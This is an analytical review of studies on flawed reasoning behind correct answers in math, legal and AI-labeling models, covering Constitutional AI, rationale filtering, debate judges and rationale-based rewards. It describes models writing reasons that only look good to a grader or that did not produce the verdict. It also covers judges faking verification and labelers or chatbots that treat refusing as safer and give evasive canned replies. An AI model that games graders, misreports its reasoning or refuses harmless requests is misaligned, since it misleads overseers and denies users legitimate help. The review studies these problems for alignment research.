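The best measurements of reasoning after outcome-based training come from mathematics. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to competition problems from two models trained this way, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Mathematics graduate students checked every step and counted a solution as sound only if each step followed from the problem and the steps before it.

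| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 | 46% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 | 42% |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 | 50% |

Half of the right answers came with flawed reasoning, and on the hardest problems all of them did. One common flaw was guessing from examples, such as working out a few small cases and stating the pattern as the result without a proof. This works well when the answer is a single number, and a reward that depends only on the number is the same with or without a proof.

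Guo and colleagues worry that such solutions spread when developers train new models on them. In their table, 57.7% of the right answers to problems sampled from OpenMathReasoning have sound reasoning, so the flawed share would be 42%, which is still a lot to train on. Their text gives 57.7% as the flawed share, which seems to be a slip.

Guo and colleagues attribute the flawed reasoning to outcome-based rewards, but the study doesn't compare these models with similar ones that received feedback on each step. The flaws could equally come from the difficulty of the problems or from habits the models had before reward training. Outcome-based training can leave half of the right answers with bad reasoning, but the study didn't measure how much better another kind of training would do.

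A legal study comes closer to a comparison, though it measures the wrong thing for this purpose. In *LegalReasoner*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 58,130 Hong Kong cases and trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B to predict whether the court supported the plaintiff's claim. The baseline learned from the judgments alone, while another version also learned from the disputed points and a step-by-step analysis. The full system added a second model that checked each step as the first one wrote it, identified the type of any error and corrected it.

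| Version | Right decisions | Accuracy on individual parts of the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on judgments only | 72.4% | 55.7% |
| Trained on disputed points and steps | 74.5% | 58.4% |
| Same, with each step checked and corrected | 80.3% | 65.4% |

Training on the steps added only about two points. Most of the gain came from checking steps while the model was answering. All of these scores compare rulings, so they don't measure how often a correct ruling had a sound analysis. That share could have fallen, stayed the same or risen.

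Shi, Zhu and colleagues rated each step in the checker's training data on three measures and kept the lowest rating. GPT-4 judged whether the step was correct and whether it moved the analysis forward. The third rating, "potential", was based on how often a model reached the court's decision when it finished the analysis from that step several times.

A step with a hidden error gets a high rating for potential, which measures how likely the step is to lead to the right answer. If a model wrongly finds Sophia and Ava "not diverse", nearly every way of finishing the analysis ends in "no jurisdiction", the right decision. The correctness rating therefore has to reflect the error, and that rating depends on GPT-4's judgment. Researchers in mathematics have also labeled steps by whether they lead to the right answer, which saves paying people to read them. By itself, this method misses wrong steps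 that lead to right answers, as outcome-only training does.

The obvious remedy is to have someone judge a model's reasons and reward good ones. The main objection is that the model may learn to write reasons that only look good to the judge. For example, if the judge is another model, as lenient as the ones that graded the predicted Korean judgments, the model being trained could be rewarded for mentioning roughly the right concept without applying it.

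The problem is worse if the written analysis didn't produce the verdict. Rewarding the text might then teach the model to write better explanations while it keeps using the same shortcut. A grader would find a smaller share of flawed analyses, and anyone who relied on the analysis would have less warning of the next mistake. But better reasons might also lead to better verdicts, as they apparently did in the Korean researchers' one training run that rewarded both.

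Different training data may avoid part of this problem. Bench-Capon retrained his networks on ineligible applicants who each failed exactly one condition. The networks still learned only from verdicts, but ignoring a condition now lowered their scores. Two of the three networks learned the new set. They scored about 98% on the harder test, up from between 72% and 77%, and still scored about 99% on the original one. The pensionable ages they learned were still badly wrong, at 45 for women and 50 for men, though the five-year difference was correct.

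Choosing cases this way requires knowing the conditions beforehand. Bench-Capon thought this a serious drawback, because the appeal of neural networks was that nobody would need to understand the domain. This drawback matters less for a written statute, which usually lists its conditions.

*PROSE* (2026) builds similar cases for criminal law, where models that predict judgments lean toward guilty verdicts. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rewrites the facts of a case so that one legal condition changes and the charge no longer holds. If the new fact is self-defense, for instance, it has to fit the people and the order of events in the original fight. The text must not include phrases such as "not guilty" that would give away the answer. The same model then reviews each rewritten case and sends failures back for up to two more attempts. If it applies self-defense incorrectly, it may write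 a bad case and then approve it, leaving that case with the wrong label.

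## How far can the rationales of an AI labeler be trusted?

Whether a flawed rationale does harm depends mostly on how developers use it. One well-known labeling method discards the rationale, so bad reasoning doesn't make a correct label less useful. Other developers use rationales to filter out bad labels or to train new models, and then the reasoning matters even when the label is correct.

Most rationales behind correct labels seem passable, at least on easy comparisons. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored only rationales whose label was correct, and about one in nine failed to name the actual mistake in the worse answer. On a small set of harder comparisons, some models appeared to do much worse.

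### From a written principle to a label

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic trained a chatbot to be less harmful without any human labels for harm. In an invented example of the process, a user asks what to put in a neighbor's dog's food to stop it barking at night.

1. The chatbot writes two responses. Response A suggests a sleeping pill. Response B advises against drugging the dog and suggests talking to the neighbor.
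2. A program picks one of 16 written principles at random and builds a multiple-choice question from the principle, the conversation and the two responses. One principle asks which response is less harmful, and tells the labeler to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. In one version of the method, the labeler reasons step by step before it answers. This text is the rationale.
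4. The program reads off the probabilities that the labeler gives to "(A)" and "(B)" as its answer and scales them to add up to 1. If they are 0.12 and 0.28, they become 0.30 and 0.70.
5. The conversation, the two responses and these two numbers become one training example for a preference model, which learns to score responses. The chatbot then trains to write responses that score well.

The rationale is not part of the training example in step 5. It affects the preference model only through the two numbers.

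Writing a rationale usually commits the labeler to one option, so the probabilities it then gives are close to 0% or 100%. The researchers found that these were far too confident, and that limiting them to 40–60% gave better results than limiting them to 20–80% or leaving them unlimited. Without a limit, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses.

Suppose one labeler picks B because A could poison the dog, which is a sound reason. Another picks B because B "declines the request", wrongly assuming that declining is always less harmful. Both are almost certain of B, so the limit lowers both probabilities to 0.60, and the two training examples are identical.

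The difference shows up when a user asks how much of a vet-prescribed painkiller to give her dog. One response repeats the dose on the label and suggests calling the vet if she is unsure, and the other declines to discuss medication. A labeler that treats declining as safer wrongly picks the second response, just as a model that misread the diversity rule would reach the wrong conclusion once Sophia's claim rose to $84,000.

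Something similar may have happened with human labelers. In earlier work, Anthropic asked people to choose the more harmless of two responses. The researchers think many of these labels favored evasive answers, and the chatbot trained on them often gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that".

### What happens to the rationale

| Use of the rationale | Effect of a flawed rationale behind a right label |
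|---|---|
| Developers discard it | None on that training example |
| A person or a model checks it to audit or filter the labels | The right label may be thrown out |
| A new model trains on its text | The new model may learn to reason the same way |

The preference model in *Constitutional AI* is not trained on rationales, but a developer could still read a sample of them to find out how the labeler interprets the principles. Several recent methods do train on the rationales, including two discussed below.

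### Filtering labels by their rationales

In a hypothetical example, a labeler gets 90 of 100 labels right. Its rationale is flawed for 20 of the 90 right labels (22%) and for 8 of the 10 wrong ones. A developer decides to keep only the labels whose rationales pass a check.

| Filter | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Share of kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 90% |
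| The checker catches every flaw | 70 | 2 | 97% |
| The checker misses half the flaws | 80 | 6 | 93% |
| The checker catches every flaw, but only 2 of the wrong labels have one | 70 | 8 | 90% |

With a perfect checker, the developer gets much cleaner labels but loses 20 good ones. A model can produce more labels at little cost, but the lost 20 are probably not a random sample. Labelers are more likely to garble their reasons on difficult comparisons, so the filter would leave an easier set of examples than the developer started with.

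The developer could instead send the 28 flagged labels to people. If the reviewers were always right, 98 of the 100 labels would end up correct. If they were right 80% of the time, about 92 would, which is hardly better than leaving the labels unchanged.

In every row of the table but the last, flaws are far more common in rationales for wrong labels (80%) than in rationales for correct ones (22%), so filtering out labels with flawed rationales raises the share that are correct. The last row is more worrying. If a labeler can write clean-looking rationales for wrong labels, the filter discards correct labels without raising that share.

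In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and write down their reasons, then gave the same pairs to twelve models. When a model disagreed with the people, its rationale could still be consistent with its own verdict, so a checker that tests only whether the rationale supports the label would pass it. Asking the models for a rationale also didn't reliably bring their verdicts closer to people's.

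*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes how such rationales arise in experiments where a judge model decides whether another model's answer is right, in some formats after also reading a critic's view. When judges rejected correct answers, they had typically reasoned their way to the wrong verdict, for example by deriving a slightly wrong rule for a puzzle. When they accepted wrong answers, they had usually checked too little.

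The same study found correct verdicts that the labeler had not really checked. OpenAI's gpt-oss did its own checking when it read only one side. When it read opening statements from both the proposer and the critic, it often took a shortcut, such as restating a debater's claim as if it had verified it, even when its verdict was correct. Two Qwen models, by contrast, worked the problem out themselves for nearly every correct verdict. So for some labelers, how far a correct label's rationale can be trusted may depend on what else is in the prompt.

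A filter can use the labeler's internal activations instead of its rationale. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of 50 judge models. They used a benchmark designed so that the better-looking answer is the worse one. The judges' own verdicts agreed with the human labels 46% of the time, while the probes agreed 85% of the time, or 69% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features.

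The probes can also flag labels that are likely to be wrong, though they need some human labels to learn from. The gain was small on other benchmarks. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the judges agreed with the labels 54.5% of the time after averaging over both answer orders, and the probes agreed 54.8% of the time. Mukherjee and Sitaram point out that finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model used it, so a probe can't establish whether a rationale was faithful.

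### Planted errors

Li and colleagues built their test so that they would know exactly what a good rationale has to mention. They took 2,092 questions on medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. For most of them, GPT-4o expanded the correct answer into a short explanation. It then wrote a second answer containing one planted error of four possible types:

- **Fabrication:** an invented but plausible fact.
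- **Logical reversal:** a relationship turned around, such as a necessary condition presented as a sufficient one.
- **Overclaim:** a qualified statement made absolute.
- **Omission:** an essential condition left out.

For example, an answer might say that a federal court can hear any suit between citizens of different states, omitting the diversity rule's requirement that more than $75,000 be at stake.

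Seven models each compared the two answers, wrote a rationale of two to four sentences and named the better answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of the seven, then graded rationales whose verdict was right. A rationale passed if it identified the planted error. It failed if it only called one answer more accurate or blamed a different error.

On the full set, Li and colleagues scored 100 rationales for each model. Of these 700, 622 passed and 78 (11%) failed. The failure rate only approximates the share of flawed rationales. It includes rationales that were merely conclusory, and it misses some real flaws, because a rationale could still pass if it named the planted error but added something false.

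The harder set contains the 245 questions that at least one of the seven models got wrong.

| Model | Rationales that passed, hard set | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 75–100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.7% | 57–100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3% | 50–100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% | 25–100 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 33–100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.2% | 23–77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 11–78 |

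The large gap between Google's two models is probably based on only a handful of rationales. The percentages and intervals fit 4 passes out of 9 for Flash and 5 out of 6 for Pro. If those are the counts and the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large in Pro's favor about one time in six. Li and colleagues call these scores exploratory.

GPT-4o-mini's 75% is also misleading because the model got few of the hard questions right. It gave both a correct verdict and a passing rationale on only 20% of the hard questions, compared with 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

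The correct answer also always came first in the version of the questions used for these scores. A model that tends to choose the first answer would therefore reach some correct verdicts because of the order alone. Li and colleagues measured accuracy in both orders but scored rationales only in the original order.

To check the scoring, one person read 120 rationales, including all 78 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had failed. The person agreed with the model on 110 (a kappa of 0.83). In the other ten, the model had failed a rationale that the person accepted, and six of these involved omissions. By the person's count, 68 of the 700 rationales failed, or just under 10%.

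The person found no mistakes in the 42 passes sampled, but about 7% of all passes could still be wrong, which would bring the failure rate to roughly 16%. The person could also see the model's marks while grading, which probably raised the agreement between the two.

The test included 296 law questions, 74 for each type of error, all from a set of multiple-choice questions for lawyers. Li and colleagues don't publish a separate rationale score for them. The results on omissions may be the most relevant to law, because leaving out a condition is much like skipping an element of a legal rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of the seven models on the hard set overall, at 90%, but it was right only 59% of the time when the error was an omission. Li and colleagues warn that legal and policy review is sensitive to missing qualifiers, and that the most accurate judge overall may not be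 the best one for that work.

### True reasons that don't help

Checking whether a rationale is correct can also miss what it leaves out. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied explanations of denied requests, such as applications for public housing. In one case, a family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a home it could live in, and either fact bars it from public housing under federal rules. Google's Gemma-4-12B explained that the assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. A family that followed this explanation would reduce its assets, reapply and be denied again because of the home.

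As with Sophia's claim, one failed condition was enough for a "no". The verdict is right and the explanation contains no error, so the analysis is clean by the usual definition, but it is incomplete in a way that matters to the family.

Arunkumar programmed seven sets of rules, covering food assistance, public housing, student aid and access to computer systems. This let him calculate whether changing the facts an explanation cites could reverse the decision. In six of the seven sets, when a request failed for two or more independent reasons, fixing only one almost never reversed the decision. He collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models and had three models judge a sample of 2,800.

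The judges rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on several questions. The table shows how well two of the ratings separated explanations that could help the applicant from those that couldn't, measured by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen helpful explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen unhelpful one, with ties counting half. Random ratings would score about 0.5.

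| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | AUROC, "are the reasons correct?" | AUROC, "would acting on it work?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The correctness question predictably failed to pick out helpful explanations, since most of the unhelpful ones gave true reasons. More worryingly, the correctness ratings were barely better than chance at identifying explanations that named a rule that really applied (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56). The judges passed nearly everything, including reasons that were not the real ones. A developer who filtered labels with that question would get results close to those in the bottom row of the filtering table.

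The second question worked very well for the two stronger judges. For a labeler, the equivalent might be to ask which change to a response would reverse the verdict, then make that change and ask for a new label. This extrapolates from Arunkumar's results, because those judges rated explanations of decisions that a program had computed exactly. Without the program, nobody would have known that GPT-6 Luna was a good judge of the second question and Qwen3.8-27B a poor one. The calculation also relies on another model to pick out the facts each explanation cites, though it reached the same result as a human reader on 95% of a sample of 200.

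### Choosing between two legal answers

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models choose the better of two answers to a legal question, which is what a labeler does. It has 1,331 pairs of answers in Chinese, on tasks from reciting statutes to predicting judgments and drafting indictments. Many of the original questions asked only for a final answer. Huang and colleagues rewrote them to ask for an analysis as well, because the reasoning often contains errors that can't be seen in the final answer.

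Legal annotators wrote rubrics, and a program or a model scored the answers. Huang and colleagues then paired answers with clearly different scores and kept a pair only if a person agreed on which answer was better. The table shows how often four of the models picked the better answer, with and without a reference answer in the prompt.

| Model | All tasks | All tasks, with reference | Decision tasks | Decision tasks, with reference |
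|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 91.8% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 88.7% | 78.9% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 86.1% | 76.7% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 79.3% | 76.2% | 81.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the models tested but still chose the worse answer about one time in eight. With a reference answer, it made more than a third fewer mistakes. The gain was largest on decision tasks, which include predicting sentences and judgments. This suggests that many of the wrong labels came from lacking the correct verdict. On drafting tasks, where no single text is correct, the reference helped much less, raising the model's score from 82.7% to 85.5%.

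These scores may overstate how well the models would do in real use, where a labeler would face many closer comparisons. The benchmark leaves out pairs with similar scores and pairs with disagreement in the human check. Even on the remaining pairs, two people working independently on a 5% sample agreed only 79% of the time.

Huang and colleagues score only the choice, so LegalRewardBench doesn't measure how often a right choice came with a flawed rationale. Its results show that legal training doesn't guarantee good labels. LegalOne-8B, a model specialized in law, scored 74.7%, slightly less than the general-purpose Qwen3-8B, at 75.7%.

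### Training on the rationale itself

If a new model learns from the text of rationales, a right label with bad reasons is no longer harmless. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, tried to teach the difference. They started with about 12,000 pairs of responses for which people had already marked the better one, and collected eight judgments of each pair from two models. They scored each rationale from 0 to 1 on three qualities: soundness (its evidence is real and its inferences follow), coverage (it deals with the differences that matter) and decision support (its findings justify the verdict). The rationale's score Q is the geometric mean of the three:

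Q = (soundness × coverage × decision support)^(1/3)

The judgment's total score also depends on the verdict. O is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1:

total = (O + λQ) / (1 + λ)

With λ at 0.5, a right verdict scores 0.97 with a good rationale (Q = 0.9) and 0.77 with a poor one (Q = 0.3). A wrong verdict with a good rationale scores 0.30. A right verdict therefore always scores higher than a wrong one, and rationale quality determines the ranking only among judgments with the same verdict.

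This matters most for pairs on which all eight judgments are right, because the verdicts alone then give the model nothing to compare. For these pairs, Sun and colleagues trained the model to prefer the best rationale over the worst. About 3,000 of their 8,000 training comparisons are of this kind. They also trained versions of the same two small models on verdicts alone. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks unlike the training data.

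| Model | Trained on | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Verdicts only | 73.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdicts and rationales | 76.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verdicts only | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verdicts and rationales | 67.0% | 42.6% |

Better rationales went with better verdicts in all four comparisons. This evidence is more useful than that from the mathematics study of outcome-only training, which had no comparison group. But the gains are modest. Qwen3-8B's gain on JudgeBench is about 13 of 350 pairs. The versions trained on verdicts alone may also have had fewer training comparisons, because they could not use pairs on which every judgment was right.

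Other models scored the rationales, so the weaknesses of model graders carry over into the training. Under the formula, a single claim with no support at all reduces both soundness and the whole score to zero, even if the verdict doesn't depend on that claim. GPT-3.5's stray remark about diversity made its answer fail LegalBench's correctness grade, and it could make the answer fail here too.

In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a model to apply rules that look more like statutes. The model decides whether a user's message complies with each policy on a company's list. It learns first from examples with written reasoning, then from rewards based on its verdict and a score for the quality of its reasoning.

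During the reward stage, Kazemi Rad and colleagues also ask the model for a verdict without reasoning and compare the two. The basic reward depends on what the reasoning changed:

| Verdict without reasoning | Verdict with reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.5 |
| Right | Right | +1.0 on difficult cases, +0.8 on easy ones |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.25 |

A reward for correct verdicts would treat the top two rows alike. In the second row, the model would have reached the correct verdict anyway, so its written reasons are weak evidence of why it did.

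The second row may describe most cases. The finished model's average F1 score across six tests was 89.3 out of 100 when it never wrote out its reasoning and 89.7 when it always did. Reasoning helped somewhat more on policies the model had not seen in training, raising the score from 86.6 to 88.2. Averages can be similar even when verdicts on individual messages differ, so these figures don't show how often the reasoning made a difference.

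### Are wrong reasons harmless if the label is right?

When developers discard a labeler's rationales and train only on its labels, flawed rationales almost certainly can't do harm. Two labelers that give the same labels to the same pairs produce identical training data for the preference model, even if one of them misunderstood every principle.

*Constitutional AI* also gives an example of flawed reasons accompanying good results. In an earlier stage of training, the chatbot criticized its own response based on a principle and then rewrote it. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten responses were generally less harmful than the originals. With large models, skipping the criticism made no noticeable difference. The researchers kept it mainly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

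The argument's weak point is that it depends on the labels being right. Developers use AI labelers because nobody can check every label, and the chatbot in *Constitutional AI* needed 182,831 of them for harmlessness alone. If people check a sample and find 90% of the labels right, they still don't know which rule the labeler is following, and that rule determines how it labels pairs unlike those in the sample.

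Suppose a labeler always picks the response that declines. On 100 pairs where 95 of the requests are dangerous and 5 are innocent, it gets 95 labels right. On 100 pairs where half the requests are innocent, it gets 50 right. The harmlessness labels in *Constitutional AI* came from prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and this shortcut would do well on such a set. A person who read even a few dozen of the rationales might notice the repeated praise for refusals.

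Some direct evidence links flawed rationales to poor performance in later use. Sun and colleagues cite *RationaleRM*, a 2026 study in which models chose accurately between responses on standard benchmarks but wrote flawed rationales. Those models then performed poorly when they supplied the rewards for training other models. Sun and colleagues' own models did better on unfamiliar benchmarks after training on good rationales. Neither result shows that a flawed rationale on one pair of responses predicts a wrong label on a similar pair. The models in *RationaleRM* might have done badly for other reasons, and better training can improve verdicts and rationales separately.

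Predicting a labeler's later judgments from its rationales also depends on whether the rationales give the real reasons for its choices. If the labeler chose an answer for its length, a sound rationale for that choice doesn't show that it will judge the next pair well. Flawed rationales are more useful than sound ones for this prediction, though they can also be invented.

The first position is right about verified labels, provided the rationale isn't passed on. The second position seems better for the much larger number of unverified labels, because the labeler's reasons are some of the little evidence available about how it will behave. Under *Chenery*, American courts likewise judge a government agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave for it.

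### Exact rules and loose principles

The evidence about labelers comes mainly from Li and colleagues, Mikhailov and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In all four, models judged other models' answers and gave their reasons. Huang and colleagues test how well models judge answers in law, but they do not test the reasons the models give. Arunkumar's result concerns models that check explanations, so it is only indirect evidence about labelers.

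The rates of flawed reasoning measured in law, from about 4% to perhaps 20% or more, are also indirect evidence about an AI labeler's rationales, because those models were answering legal questions, not comparing two responses under a principle. The 11% that Li and colleagues' evaluator failed falls inside that range, but this may be a coincidence because they counted something different.

An AI labeler, like a model answering legal questions, should sometimes reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A labeler choosing between two responses has an even chance of guessing right, as on a yes-or-no question about jurisdiction. If one response is worse in several ways, the labeler can pick the better one even if it misjudges some of those differences, just as a model can correctly conclude that a legal claim fails on one element while misjudging another.

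A flaw is harder to define in a labeler's rationale than in a legal analysis. The diversity rule has two elements and a dollar figure, so calling Sophia and Ava "not diverse" is clearly wrong. The principle in the dog example lists four qualities but doesn't say how to weigh them. Suppose one response is blunt but safe, and the other is charming but dangerous. One labeler picks the safe response because ethics outweighs politeness. Another picks it because honesty is a form of politeness. The second reason is odd, but it is hard to say that it misapplies the principle, and two careful graders could easily disagree.

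A company policy like the one Kazemi Rad and colleagues use is somewhere in between, since it can spell out what it covers. Developers could do the same with their principles by listing what a response must and must not do and which requirement takes priority when two conflict. Graders would then have something like the elements of a legal rule to check. Until then, the flaws they can identify with confidence are mostly factual, such as a rationale that credits Response B with a warning that appears only in Response A.
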